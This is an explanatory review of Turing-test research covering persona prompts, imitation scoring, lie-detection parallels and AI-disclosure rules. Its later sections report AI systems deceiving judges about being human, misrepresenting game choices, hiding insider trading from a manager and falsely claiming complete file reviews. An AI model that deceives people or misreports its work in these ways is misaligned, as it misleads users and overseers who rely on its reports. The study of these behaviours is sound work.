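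Some judges who chose ELIZA were surely careless. Others had thought about it, and chose ELIZA because it did not behave like an AI. They called it sarcastic, or too rude to be a machine. One was 100% confident that it was a "typical confused person" with nothing to talk about. Another reasoned that it was being unhelpful, "which AI doesn't know how to do". But rudeness didn't always count in a witness's favour. One judge picked ELIZA over a real person, commenting, apparently about the person, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

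These verdicts show that a judge may choose a witness for its lack of ability. They don't refute Turing, because ELIZA lost about three-quarters of its games and his argument concerns machines that judges cannot tell from people. A pass shows more ability when the test is harder. Rahimov and colleagues' small model passed as human more often than not, but this shows very little ability because the chats lasted two minutes, with no person alongside for comparison.

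Judges also treated ignorance as a sign of a human, and it was a fairly reliable one. One judge chose a witness who "made an error", because the error felt human. In 1991, a judge took a real Shakespeare expert for a computer because of her knowledge. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT to write its own instructions for the Finnish game, and the stated aim was "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. The model could forget details, dodge questions and change its mind, but it had to avoid balanced, analytical arguments and understanding things too quickly.

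A defender of the capability view can say that to feign ignorance convincingly, a model must estimate what a 19-year-old in San Diego would and wouldn't have heard of. This is a skill, and it belongs with the social intelligence that Jones and Bergen describe. But ELIZA seemed ignorant because it was, and a judge who takes ignorance as a sign of being human can't easily tell feigned ignorance from real ignorance.

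By late 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A machine witness in a Turing test would have to hide this ability, because if it solved such a problem at a judge's request, it would immediately reveal that it was a machine. A machine can therefore have either great ability or a human manner without the other. In response to a similar worry, a *Science* article of August 2026 urges researchers to stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human, as CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports.

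### Imitation scored across six tasks

If ability and humanlikeness are separate, researchers should be able to measure both and compare them. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tried this on a large scale in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in October 2026, and a September 2025 preprint describes it in detail.

The researchers collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents. The three language tasks were captioning a picture, giving the first word that a cue word brings to mind, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of an image, naming three things in it, and looking at it, where the answer was a series of real or computer-generated eye movements. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges carried out 72,191 tests. In nearly all of them, the judge saw one finished answer or conversation, could not ask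 questions, and said whether a human or a machine had produced it.

Zhang and colleagues scored imitation with a measure they call imitation detectability:

detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

A score of 1 means judges were always right, and 0.5 means they did no better than guessing. A judge who answers "human" every time also produces 0.5, so Zhang and colleagues checked that judges were using both answers. They also added absurd items to catch judges who weren't paying attention.

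| Task | Human answers people judged human | Machine answers people judged machine | Detectability for people | Trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 | better than people |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 | worse than people |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

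People did only slightly better than guessing at every task. The AI judges in the last column were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into two groups. They beat people at five of the six tasks, although in the conversation task they saw one sentence at a time while people read the whole exchange.

The gap between the AI judge and human judges was widest for word associations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* reports that the AI judge recognised 91% of the machine's answers, while people recognised 47%. As French predicted, the machines' associations differed from people's, but human judges could not detect the difference from a single word. French had allowed his judge to survey people beforehand, and a trained classifier has in effect done so.

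Much of the AI judges' advantage came from their training, and neither machines nor people were consistently better judges. When Zhang and colleagues limited the classifiers to the few examples that people had received in a practice round, people did better on captions and about equally well on conversations. Without examples, ChatGPT was nearly ten points worse than people on captions but better on all three vision tasks. Untrained models also did much worse than people in *Human or Machine?*, the test with spoken dialogue. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 outperformed human judges, though GPT-4 did not.

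According to the study's abstract, there is "minimal correlation" between imitation and conventional measures of AI performance. A program can imitate people perfectly and still be wrong, for example by answering "wolf" when shown a picture of a dog so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. Among the captioning programs, GIT scored higher than BLIP on the standard measures, but BLIP imitated people better.

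The evidence behind that phrase is narrower than the phrase suggests, because Zhang and colleagues made the direct comparison only for captions. They used two standard scores, BLEU and CIDEr, which are higher when a program uses the same words as captions written by people. Such scores are weak evidence of ability in Turing's sense. In the object task, Detectron was the best imitator and also did outstandingly well on the conventional measure. GPT-4o, a general model not specially trained for any of the tasks, scored close to 0.5 on all six, so broad ability may well help a machine imitate people.

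The conversation task gives better evidence that judges don't reward ability. Readers judged BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Facebook, to be human 67% of the time when it was talking to another machine, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. ChatGPT-3.5, a stronger model, was slightly worse at imitating people. The classifier recognised BlenderBot more easily than any other language model, so its text contained signs that human readers missed.

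These readers could not question anyone, which removes the second step of Turing's argument. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran a live version, in which a judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every judge identified the machine, even when the researchers told the person to imitate one. Factors other than a lack of ability also helped give GPT-3.5 away. It sometimes said it was an AI program when a question was personal or unsafe, and its replies differed from a person's in length and timing. In 188 games with 28 participants, the researchers replaced it with a Llama 3 model whose safeguards were disabled. Judges then made some mistakes, but fewer the longer they were allowed to ask questions.

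## The view that passing shows a learned style

If extra ability adds little once a machine can hold a sensible conversation, something else must decide who wins. The second view is that a learned casual style does. The best evidence comes from San Diego, where Jones and Bergen tested the same two models with and without a persona.

### What one page of instructions changed

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it, and LLaMa won 56% with it and 38% without it. In both groups of participants, both models did worse without the persona.

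| Machine | Judges | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | students | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4.5 | Prolific | 76% | 42% |
| LLaMa | students | 45% | 26% |
| LLaMa | Prolific | 65% | 47% |

Jones and Bergen gave the models without a persona the same brief instruction and background information as GPT-4o, and asked them to keep their messages very short. The software also delayed every machine's replies to imitate the time a person would take to read and type, based on the lengths of the judge's last message and the reply. Replying too fast or not knowing the news therefore can't explain why the models without a persona did worse.

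The persona added the character of a reserved 19-year-old who uses slang and types very little. Playing this character doesn't make a model more capable, and the character's limited knowledge makes the model seem less capable.

This prompt had beaten four others in a pilot, and the winner of a pilot usually does well partly by luck. The 73% comes from new games, so luck in the pilot doesn't inflate it. But it is still the score of the best character Jones and Bergen had found, and they don't know which of the character's features mattered.

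Two findings suggest that the prompt doesn't fully explain the models' success. On Prolific, neither model did significantly worse than people even without the persona. The same instructions also multiplied GPT-4.5's odds of winning by about five, but LLaMa's by only about two. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The two models performed about equally without the persona, so GPT-4.5's advantage seems to be that it plays a character better.

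### Why a default assistant sounds like a machine

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. They then turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), this second stage favours exhaustive, well-structured replies without ambiguity or grammar mistakes. The people who write to chatbots, by contrast, leave things out, phrase requests oddly and stop when they have what they want.

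Naous and colleagues tested whether assistants could drop these habits. They told GPT-4o and three smaller assistants to play the user, avoid wordiness and make occasional typos. They also trained base models on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to write the user's side. They then used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to estimate the probability that a person wrote each opening message. The average was 90% for real users' messages, 77% to 81% for the trained base models' and 0% to 3% for the prompted assistants'.

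The assistants also often stayed helpful when playing the user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to supply it, but the prompted assistants tried to in roughly 20% to 60% of cases. In another test, the chatbot suggested a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the larger of the models that Naous and colleagues had trained. The researchers suspect the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to please whoever they are talking to.

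Comparisons of written style also suggest that the second stage of training changes how models write. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of LLaMa 3.1 came closer to human writing than any other model tested. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an earlier study in which assistants used present participial clauses (as in "smiling, she left") two to five times as often as people. GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" over 100 times as often.

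In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models imitate particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A trained classifier distinguished the imitations from real replies at least 85% of the time, and 70% to 80% of the time after the researchers tried to improve the imitations. Base models were the hardest to detect, and a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than small ones. Describing the user to the model didn't help and sometimes made detection easier, but examples of the user's writing helped a little. This fits the view that passing shows a learned style, because examples show how a person writes.

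These results come from software, but people also find models more humanlike when developers have trained them away from the assistant style. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), voters found a retrained Llama-3-8B more humanlike than the official version 89.6% of the time. The official models in that study were easy to beat, since they sometimes began responses with phrases like "I am just a language model".

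In a stricter comparison by Hasan and colleagues, 69 people played a doctor and each talked to pairs of chatbots playing the same patient. The researchers had trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to seem human. It scored 62%, compared with 54% for the ordinary assistant version and 34% for GPT-4o-mini. The eight-point gain is modest for about 200 comparisons per model. But the training barely changed Qwen's scores on two tests of emotional intelligence, so it seems to have made the model more humanlike without making it more capable.

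Pangram caught nearly all the prompted assistants, even though San Diego's judges preferred GPT-4.5 to people. Pangram had messages of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the persona's usual handful of words. It may also detect patterns that people don't notice. A persona prompt can fool judges without completely removing the assistant's style, as long as it changes the features they look at.

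### Whose performance it is

Jones and Bergen argue that a model's pass still counts if it needed a prompt. Every machine, including ELIZA, depends on someone's instructions. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave as it does when prompted, as Hasan and colleagues partly did.

This is a good answer to the objection that a prompted machine hasn't really passed. It doesn't answer the style view, because training a model to write like a shy teenager is another way of teaching it a style.

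In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen argue that a persona prompt draws on the experimenter's knowledge of a culture, which makes it hard to divide the credit between the model and the person who wrote the prompt. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) argues that being hard to tell from a person always depends on the judge and the rules of the test as well as the machine. On this account, "GPT-4.5 passed" means that it passed with a particular prompt and particular judges in a five-minute test.

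The answer therefore depends on why someone asks. A bank worried about fraud should count the model and prompt together, because a fraudster can write a prompt too, and Jones told UC San Diego that doing so is "relatively easy". A psychologist who wants to know what GPT-4.5 understands about people should credit it only with what it adds to the prompt. It still adds a good deal, because Jones and Bergen described a style and left the content of the replies to GPT-4.5, whereas ELIZA's programmer wrote its rules and stock phrases in advance.

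### Keeping the style up under questioning

Another reply to the style view is that a judge can ask anything, so a model has to keep up the style in response to any question. The 15-minute games support this, since GPT-5 and LLaMa stayed in character well enough for judges to pick them as human at least as often as they picked the real people.

In contrast, the assistants that Naous and colleagues tested often returned to their usual role. Both the models and the questions were different. Naous and colleagues designed their questions to get an assistant to start helping, while most San Diego judges made small talk. The few San Diego judges who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions were right most often, which suggests that models would be less able to keep up the style under harder questioning.

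Jones and Bergen also chose a persona that is easy to play, though staying in character for 15 minutes is still a real achievement. In the five-minute games, a typical witness sent about four messages. At five words each, that is about 20 words in which to make a mistake, and even in the 15-minute games it is only about 55. A bored teenager who doesn't know much also has an excuse for not answering a difficult question. Eugene Goostman, the program that posed as a Ukrainian boy, had a similar excuse.

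### Opponents who also wrote casually

If the person in a three-party test also writes casually, casual writing should give the machine no advantage. The San Diego transcripts partly support this, since short replies, typos and lower-case letters were signs of the human witness. Slang was slightly more typical of the machines, so GPT-4.5 may have gained an advantage by using more of it than people did.

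Casual opponents can't explain why GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% without its persona. It faced people from the same groups either way, and judges had the same time to question it. Only its instructions differed. The casual style the persona gave it may not be enough to beat a casual person, but without the persona GPT-4.5 usually lost.

The harder problem for the style view is that the persona also gave the model an age, interests and gaps in its knowledge, and judges may have responded to these. An experimenter could test this by giving one model only the typing rules and another only the personal details.

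The closest evidence gives little support to Jones and Bergen's suggestion that people might also gain from such instructions. In the three experiments of *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), researchers told people and language models to write as humanly as possible. Readers' ratings of how human the texts seemed rose by 17% to 41% for the models but did not change for the people. The people may already have seemed as human as they could, or they may not have known what readers were looking for. A detailed description of a character would help only in the second case.

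### Whether models know what it takes

Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The researchers told GPT-4.5 that it was in a Turing test and what its goal was, but it didn't adopt a style that worked until they described one.

The Finnish test gives a reason to doubt this, because ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt after reading only a few sentences about the experiment. It chose much the same kind of character as the San Diego researchers had. Its instructions also overlap with those Rahimov and colleagues wrote for their small Llama model.

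| | Jones and Bergen | Rahimov and colleagues | *Cultural Competence in Context* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompt | researchers | researchers | ChatGPT 5.2, except for the rule on length |
| Character | introverted 19-year-old | person with emotions, sarcasm and quirks | Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 |
| Length of replies | usually under five words | varied | close to the person's answer |
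| Imperfections | no full stops or apostrophes | typos and self-corrections | incomplete sentences |
| Uncertainty | knows little about the world | hesitates, changes its mind | forgets details, changes its view |

ChatGPT also listed habits to avoid, including textbook structure, bullet points and "continual friendly validation". It ended by telling the witness to write like a real person and "not like an assistant". So it could describe the default style and identify it as a giveaway. Judges then did no better than chance.

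This doesn't refute Bergen, because the researchers also helped the model. Their rule on length suppressed one of an assistant's most obvious habits and gave the model information that a witness wouldn't normally have. They didn't test ChatGPT without its prompt, so the prompt may have made little difference. ChatGPT 5.2 is also newer than GPT-4.5 and may have learnt from published accounts of earlier tests.

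The two models also had different tasks. ChatGPT wrote its instructions before the game, while GPT-4.5 without a persona had to work out a style as it played. Bergen's remark fits what GPT-4.5 did in San Diego but is probably too pessimistic about a 2026 model that has a chance to plan.

### People who write like assistants

If judges reward a casual style, people who normally write carefully are at a disadvantage. Few experimenters have measured this disadvantage. The closest figure comes from Finland, where judges who relied on colloquial language rejected the real person in 15 of the 17 cases they decided. This figure covers only answers in which the judge noticed colloquial language and gave it as a reason, so it isn't an error rate for formal writers in general.

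The evidence about experts is little more than the case of Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert in the 1991 contest. We could have learned more from the San Diego experiment, but its exit survey had no question about participants' first language. Jones and Bergen used the answers on age and education to study who judged well, but did not report which participants the judges mistook for a machine.

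Even an accurate rule can be unfair to careful writers. In Hasan and colleagues' statistical model, scoring one point lower on each of brevity, typos and lower-case letters divides the odds that a writer is human by about 13, if the other ratings are equal. The rule works for most of the San Diego participants because most of them wrote casually, but fails for those who didn't. People apply similar rules. When Hasan and colleagues asked participants how they had compared the chatbots, 17 of the 55 who replied mentioned excessive politeness or formality, and 18 mentioned features they associated with AI, such as dashes.

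Formal human writing does differ from an assistant's. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that human-written scientific texts contained more conjunctions and common function words, while language models used more negations and adverbial clauses. A judge is unlikely to notice these differences in a five-minute chat, so they do little to keep a formal writer from being mistaken for a chatbot.

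Writing in a second language could affect the verdict either way. Someone who learnt English from textbooks may write full, correct sentences that sound like an AI assistant's, while grammar mistakes may make a writer seem more human. In Hasan and colleagues' model, natural, idiomatic phrasing counts as a sign of a machine. A judge at Reading in 2008 rejected an international student but didn't mention his English, so the case doesn't show whether it affected the verdict.

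## The view that passing shows skill at deception

The third view of the imitation game is that passing shows skill at deception. A program that claims to be a teenager is telling the judge something false, as well as imitating how teenagers write. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and that they seem to be very good at it.

Small talk supports this view because a language model has no hometown, job or weekend, so it has to invent almost every answer about its life. These inventions must stay plausible and consistent through follow-up questions. Judges in San Diego also knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine, so those who picked GPT-4.5 as the human believed it despite the warning. On this view, passing takes more than a casual manner but doesn't require general intelligence.

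### What counts as deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, to "cause to believe what is false", is too broad because it also covers an honest person whom a judge takes for a machine. Many philosophers therefore use "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether or not it is intended, and keep "deceive" for doing it on purpose.

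Researchers who study AI often define deception without referring to intention, since they disagree about whether language models have intentions. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) count a message as deceptive if it contradicts information the model has and if a reader's belief in it would help the model achieve the goal in its instructions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) similarly focuses on whether false beliefs serve the system's objectives, regardless of its mental states.

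*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sets a higher standard, using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by looking like a twig. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learnt that whining works, which is conditioned deception. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, because the player acts on an expectation of what the opponent will believe.

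| Definition | Honest person taken for a machine | ELIZA taken for a person | GPT-4.5 with persona taken for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes a false belief | yes | yes | yes |
| Gives false information that serves its instructions | no | no | yes |
| Intends to cause a belief it knows is false | no | no | disputed |
| Acts because of the effect on the judge's mind | no | no | not established |

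ELIZA meets only the first definition, because it followed fixed rules and had no goal that judges' mistakes could serve. If anyone deceived the judges who took it for a person, the experimenters did, by placing the program behind the screen.

GPT-4.5 is a harder case because the experimenters told it that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge. Its false answers served that goal, so they meet Taylor and Bergen's definition. Whether it intended to deceive depends partly on how one regards role-play. An actor says false things to an audience that knows they are false, and Smith and colleagues suspect that models often treat deceptive roles as fiction too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret agent in a test of honesty, it described its posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. It almost always gave its real identity when told that it could stop the role-play.

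The imitation game differs from a play because the judge doesn't know which witness is acting. It is more like poker, where players have agreed that others may bluff. Some philosophers hold that a false statement made under such an agreement isn't a lie. On this account, two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their highest price aren't lying when they do, because neither is vouching for the figure. But a successful bluff still deceives the opponent, so Jones's word "lying" is more open to dispute than "deception".

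A prompt might also change what a model believes, in which case its false answers would be mistakes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to give up the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-4.5 well, because its instructions described the game and so made clear that it was pretending.

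Even if GPT-4.5 deceived the judges, the plan wasn't its own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares a model in this position to a person who reads out a misleading script when a certain situation arises. The listener may be deceived, but whoever wrote the script devised the strategy. The comparison only partly fits the San Diego study, because GPT-4.5 had to choose false details to suit each judge's questions.

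Smith and colleagues suggest distinguishing tactics from habit by changing what the target seems to believe and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably following a habit. A researcher could likewise check whether a machine witness changes its approach when a judge becomes suspicious, which a win rate doesn't show.

### Honest witnesses who aren't believed

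In a Turing-style test, the machine has to make the judge believe something false, while the human witness can tell the truth. But telling the truth doesn't help the human witness if the judge doubts them, and research on lie detection shows that people often doubt honest speakers.

The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges, in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). Judges without special training or equipment were right 54% of the time. They judged 61% of true statements and 53% of lies to be true. These figures resemble those from the 2024 two-party Turing test.

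| | Lie-detection studies | Turing test with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges accept the honest party | 61% | 67% |
| Judges accept the deceptive party | 53% | 54% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The match may be partly accidental, since both pairs of percentages depend on how readily judges give the benefit of the doubt. Still, in both cases judges were only slightly able to tell the two groups apart, and they rejected at least a third of the honest ones. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so a witness who tries hard to prove that they are human could do worse. Brian Christian's prize in 2009 is a counterexample, but few witnesses prepare as he did.

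The communication researcher Timothy Levine has an explanation for some of these errors. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he argues that how honest someone seems depends on a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, which has little to do with whether the person is telling the truth. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) calls people "mismatched" if their manner gives the wrong impression, such as smooth liars whom judges believe and awkward honest people whom judges doubt. Kevin Warwick, who convinced none of his six judges at Bletchley Park, may have been mismatched, but six conversations on one day can't show that judges would always doubt him.

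*Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* challenges part of this explanation. In its analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, accuracy varied from message to message but not from speaker to speaker. Some people may still look dishonest in general, because judges would be wrong about them when they told the truth and right when they lied, and the two could cancel out in the accuracy figures. *Deceptively simple* describes separate measures for how easily judges can tell a speaker's lies from their truths and how truthful the speaker seems overall.

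Only the second measure matters for a human witness. The witness is always telling the truth about being human, so a manner that arouses suspicion always leads the judge into error.

Being disbelieved in a lie-detection study is therefore similar to being mistaken for a machine in the imitation game, but the two are probably not the same phenomenon. Judges in lie-detection studies usually assess whether a statement is true, and many of the cues they use, such as eye contact and posture, don't exist in a text chat. In the imitation game, a person can give only true answers and still be judged a machine because the answers are dull. A person can also invent a hometown, and the correct verdict is still "human". Showing that the same trait causes both errors would require the same people to take part in both kinds of study, with several judges assessing each person.

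Lie-detection research also doesn't readily explain results as lopsided as GPT-4.5's, where judges were right 27% of the time. Levine doubts a 2020 finding that distrustful judges rated honest people as more deceitful than liars, which the researchers attributed to false beliefs about cues. He argues that cues such as blinking carry almost no information, so relying on them should bring accuracy close to chance, not far below it. A much lower score requires either a strongly misleading cue or an unrepresentative set of speakers. An experimenter can create such a cue with a persona prompt, by telling a model to display whatever judges take as a sign of being human, whereas ordinary liars have much less control over how they come across.

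### Winning without deceiving

Suppose a judge talks to two people, both of whom tell the truth, and must name one of them as the machine. The person not named wins without having deceived anyone. If a machine takes that person's place, it may also win some rounds because the judge disbelieved the other person, and its win rate alone can't show how many.

The win rate also depends on more than the attempt to deceive, since GPT-4.5 had the same aim with and without its persona but won only half as often without it. A win doesn't prove that the judge held a false belief, because a judge who suspects both witnesses may guess. Confidence ratings help separate guesses from firm beliefs. Counting a machine's false statements wouldn't show whether it deceived the judge either, because people can deceive by staying silent or by saying something true but misleading.

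A defender of the deception view could answer that only the outcome matters. A con artist who succeeds because a rival happens to look shifty has still taken the victim's money. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict harm, but it makes a three-party test an odd choice. A fraud victim usually talks to the fraudster alone, as in a two-party test, with no honest person for comparison.

### Models that mislead without instructions

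The imitation game shows whether a model can mislead people when told to, while other experiments examine whether models do so without being told to. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play games in which two players each choose A or B and earn points that depend on both choices. The instructions didn't mention deception. The model chose first, then sent the other player a message before that player chose. The researchers recorded a misrepresentation if the model had picked A but wrote that it had picked B.

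In the main game, one player's gain was the other's loss, so a player could benefit from sending a false message. In a comparison game, every outcome was worth zero. Eleven models misrepresented their choice more often in the main game, though the result held for only four of them after a correction for the number of comparisons. Taylor and Bergen also changed the order of play so that the message came too late to influence the other player. Eleven models misrepresented their choice more often when the message could still have an influence. A reminder that "lying is morally wrong" reduced the behaviour in eight models. With the reminder, GPT-4 Turbo stopped misrepresenting its choice entirely, while Llama 3 70B still did so fairly often.

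Changing the order of play is close to the check that Smith and colleagues recommend, because it shows whether a model's false messages depend on whether they could have an effect. But Taylor and Bergen don't claim that the models intend to deceive. Their experiment also doesn't show that the models are good at deceiving, since no person had to decide whether to believe the messages.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical kind of falsehood in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files and report how they had done it, then compared each report with a record of what the model had opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the model had not looked at every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (53%)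 or didn't mention the gap (27%). Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had looked at every file.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately measured this without inferring intention. A model could leave out the gap because it had lost track of the files, or because a report of complete work tends to earn approval. Shkolnikov uses two coins to show why we can't settle such questions from the output alone. One coin determines whether a program writes that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it writes that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the program writes that it will make the trade and hide it, although nothing in it favours misleading anyone.

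A model's written reasoning can be better evidence of deception than passing the test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model trading shares received an inside tip. Before reporting to its manager, the model sometimes wrote that it couldn't admit to using the tip. Shkolnikov objects that even here the experimenters had supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity.

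| Experiment | Instruction to mislead | Recipient | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego imitation game | yes | a real judge | whether people believe the model | whether it would mislead them unasked |
| Taylor and Bergen | no | a simulated player | whether falsehoods increase when they pay | whether people would believe them |
| Smyth and colleagues | no | the user who requested the review | how often reports misstate the work | why they do |

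A model's score for misleading people without being told to also depends on the circumstances. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models in neutral conditions and with inducements to deceive. Inducements increased deception in all of them, and some models that had seemed honest became so much more deceptive that the ranking reversed. *AgentDecept* (2026) has 477 tasks that put a model under pressure, each paired with a version that doesn't. An imitation game usually has only one condition, in which the experimenters tell the model to pass as human, so the results don't show what it would do without that instruction.

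### Counterfeit people

The deception view applies most clearly when companies or criminals use machines in place of people in short chats. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such machines "counterfeit people" in 2023, comparing them to counterfeit money, which reduces trust in real money. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products. For these purposes it doesn't matter whether the model has intentions of its own, because the person using it does.

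People already face this uncertainty outside the laboratory. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 503 people in Britain, and 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Most of the experiences they described involved customer service. Few mentioned fraud, so the researchers looked for rarer cases on Reddit and found people discussing suspected bots in scams and on dating sites.

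People may seem harder to fool in laboratory tests than they are elsewhere. Jones and Bergen describe their 2024 result as a likely lower bound on deception, since their judges' only task was to look for a machine. Levine gives the comparable example of psychology experiments in which an assistant poses as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect the assistant, because nobody has asked them to look for an impostor.

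One remedy is to ask whether the other party is an AI. *RealityTest* collected 3,152 messages that people in 49 countries said they would send to find this out, and only 31% asked directly. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. The researchers then gave 17 text models roles such as bank adviser or companion, with no instructions about disclosure, and asked them the direct questions. The models said they were AIs in 8% to 92% of replies, depending on the model. A single instruction to hide this lowered the rate to below 30% for even the best models.

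Whether a model says it is an AI depends partly on the role it is given. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), 16 models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of replies under neutral instructions, but in only 36% when they played professionals such as a neurosurgeon. Adding one sentence that told them to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised disclosure from 23% to 67%. Much of a model's apparent honesty or dishonesty about itself therefore depends on a line or two of instructions.

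*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that a model should step out of any role when a user asks directly whether it is an AI, but not when the user asks about, say, its childhood. A model that followed this rule would lose many imitation games, since judges in the San Diego study asked outright whether a witness was human in 19% of their games.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act's timetable set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. California's BOT Act, in force since 2019, is narrower. It forbids people from using a bot with the intention of misleading others about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The European duty applies whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

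### People accused of being bots

Counterfeit people also harm real ones, who may have to prove they are human. In 2018, British government officials identified the Twitter account Ian56789 as a Russian bot. Its owner, a British man called Ian Shilling, appeared on Sky News to show that he existed. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that callers were accusing call-centre workers of being AI and demanding to speak to a human.

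Such cases show that the accusation happens, but not how often. The *RealityTest* survey doesn't give the rate, because it recorded when people were unsure but not whether they had been talking to a person. The error rates from Turing tests and from Yan and colleagues' group chats are only a rough guide, because researchers had asked those participants to decide who was human, while most customers never think about the question.

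Warnings may make this harm worse. According to Levine, suspicion helps people catch lies but makes them doubt more true statements, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out. If the same applies to chatbots, telling the public to be more alert, as Jones recommends, would expose more machines but also lead to more false accusations. A customer who wrongly suspects a call-centre worker of being a machine can ask for a supervisor, but the worker has few ways to prove over the phone that they are human.

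## The view that the result reflects judges' mistaken beliefs

A customer who mistakes a call-centre worker for a machine must have some idea of what machines sound like. On the fourth view of the imitation game, such ideas decide who wins, even when they are wrong. An unchanged machine's score could then change if judges changed their minds about machines or the experimenters recruited different judges.

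Two verdicts that Rathi and colleagues publish from a two-party test illustrate such beliefs. One judge was 100% confident that a person was an AI, and asked "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving" (a Thanksgiving meal with friends). Another was 100% confident that GPT-4o was human because it wrote "hbu" (how about you) and "prob". But people do bring guacamole to parties, and a language model can abbreviate words as easily as it can spell them out.

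Judges with similar backgrounds may share such beliefs. When Rathi and colleagues gave transcripts to readers from the same student population as the original judges, the readers agreed with the judges' verdicts 68% of the time. In their earlier version of the experiment, reported in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), the readers and judges came from different populations and agreed only 55% of the time. The two experiments also used different conversations, so background may not explain the whole difference.

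### Information that judges miss

Zhao and colleagues tested this view most thoroughly, with 3,824 human judges. They used material from the Strange Stories test, in which people read short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings and explain why a character said or did something. People and GPT models answered the questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers so that judges couldn't recognise the machine by its mistakes. Each judge read one story and two answers, one from a person and one from a model. Half the judges had to find the human's answer and half the AI's, and all then explained their choice.

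Zhao and colleagues measured encoding, the information in the answers about who wrote them, by describing each answer with 12 features, including length, typos, punctuation and needless repetition. A simple statistical model used the differences between two answers to identify the person's. It was right 92.5% of the time when the other answer came from GPT-5. The researchers had chosen the features from explanations that human and AI judges gave, so the model relied mostly on things a reader could notice.

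Human judges used much less of this information. Their sensitivity (d′) with GPT-5's answers was 0.77 when they looked for the AI and 0.27 when they looked for the human, or about 65% and 55% correct. When GPT-5 judged the same answers, it scored 2.09 and 2.01. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ from a few verdicts per pair and adjusted perfect scores, so a judge who was never wrong would have scored only about 2.6.

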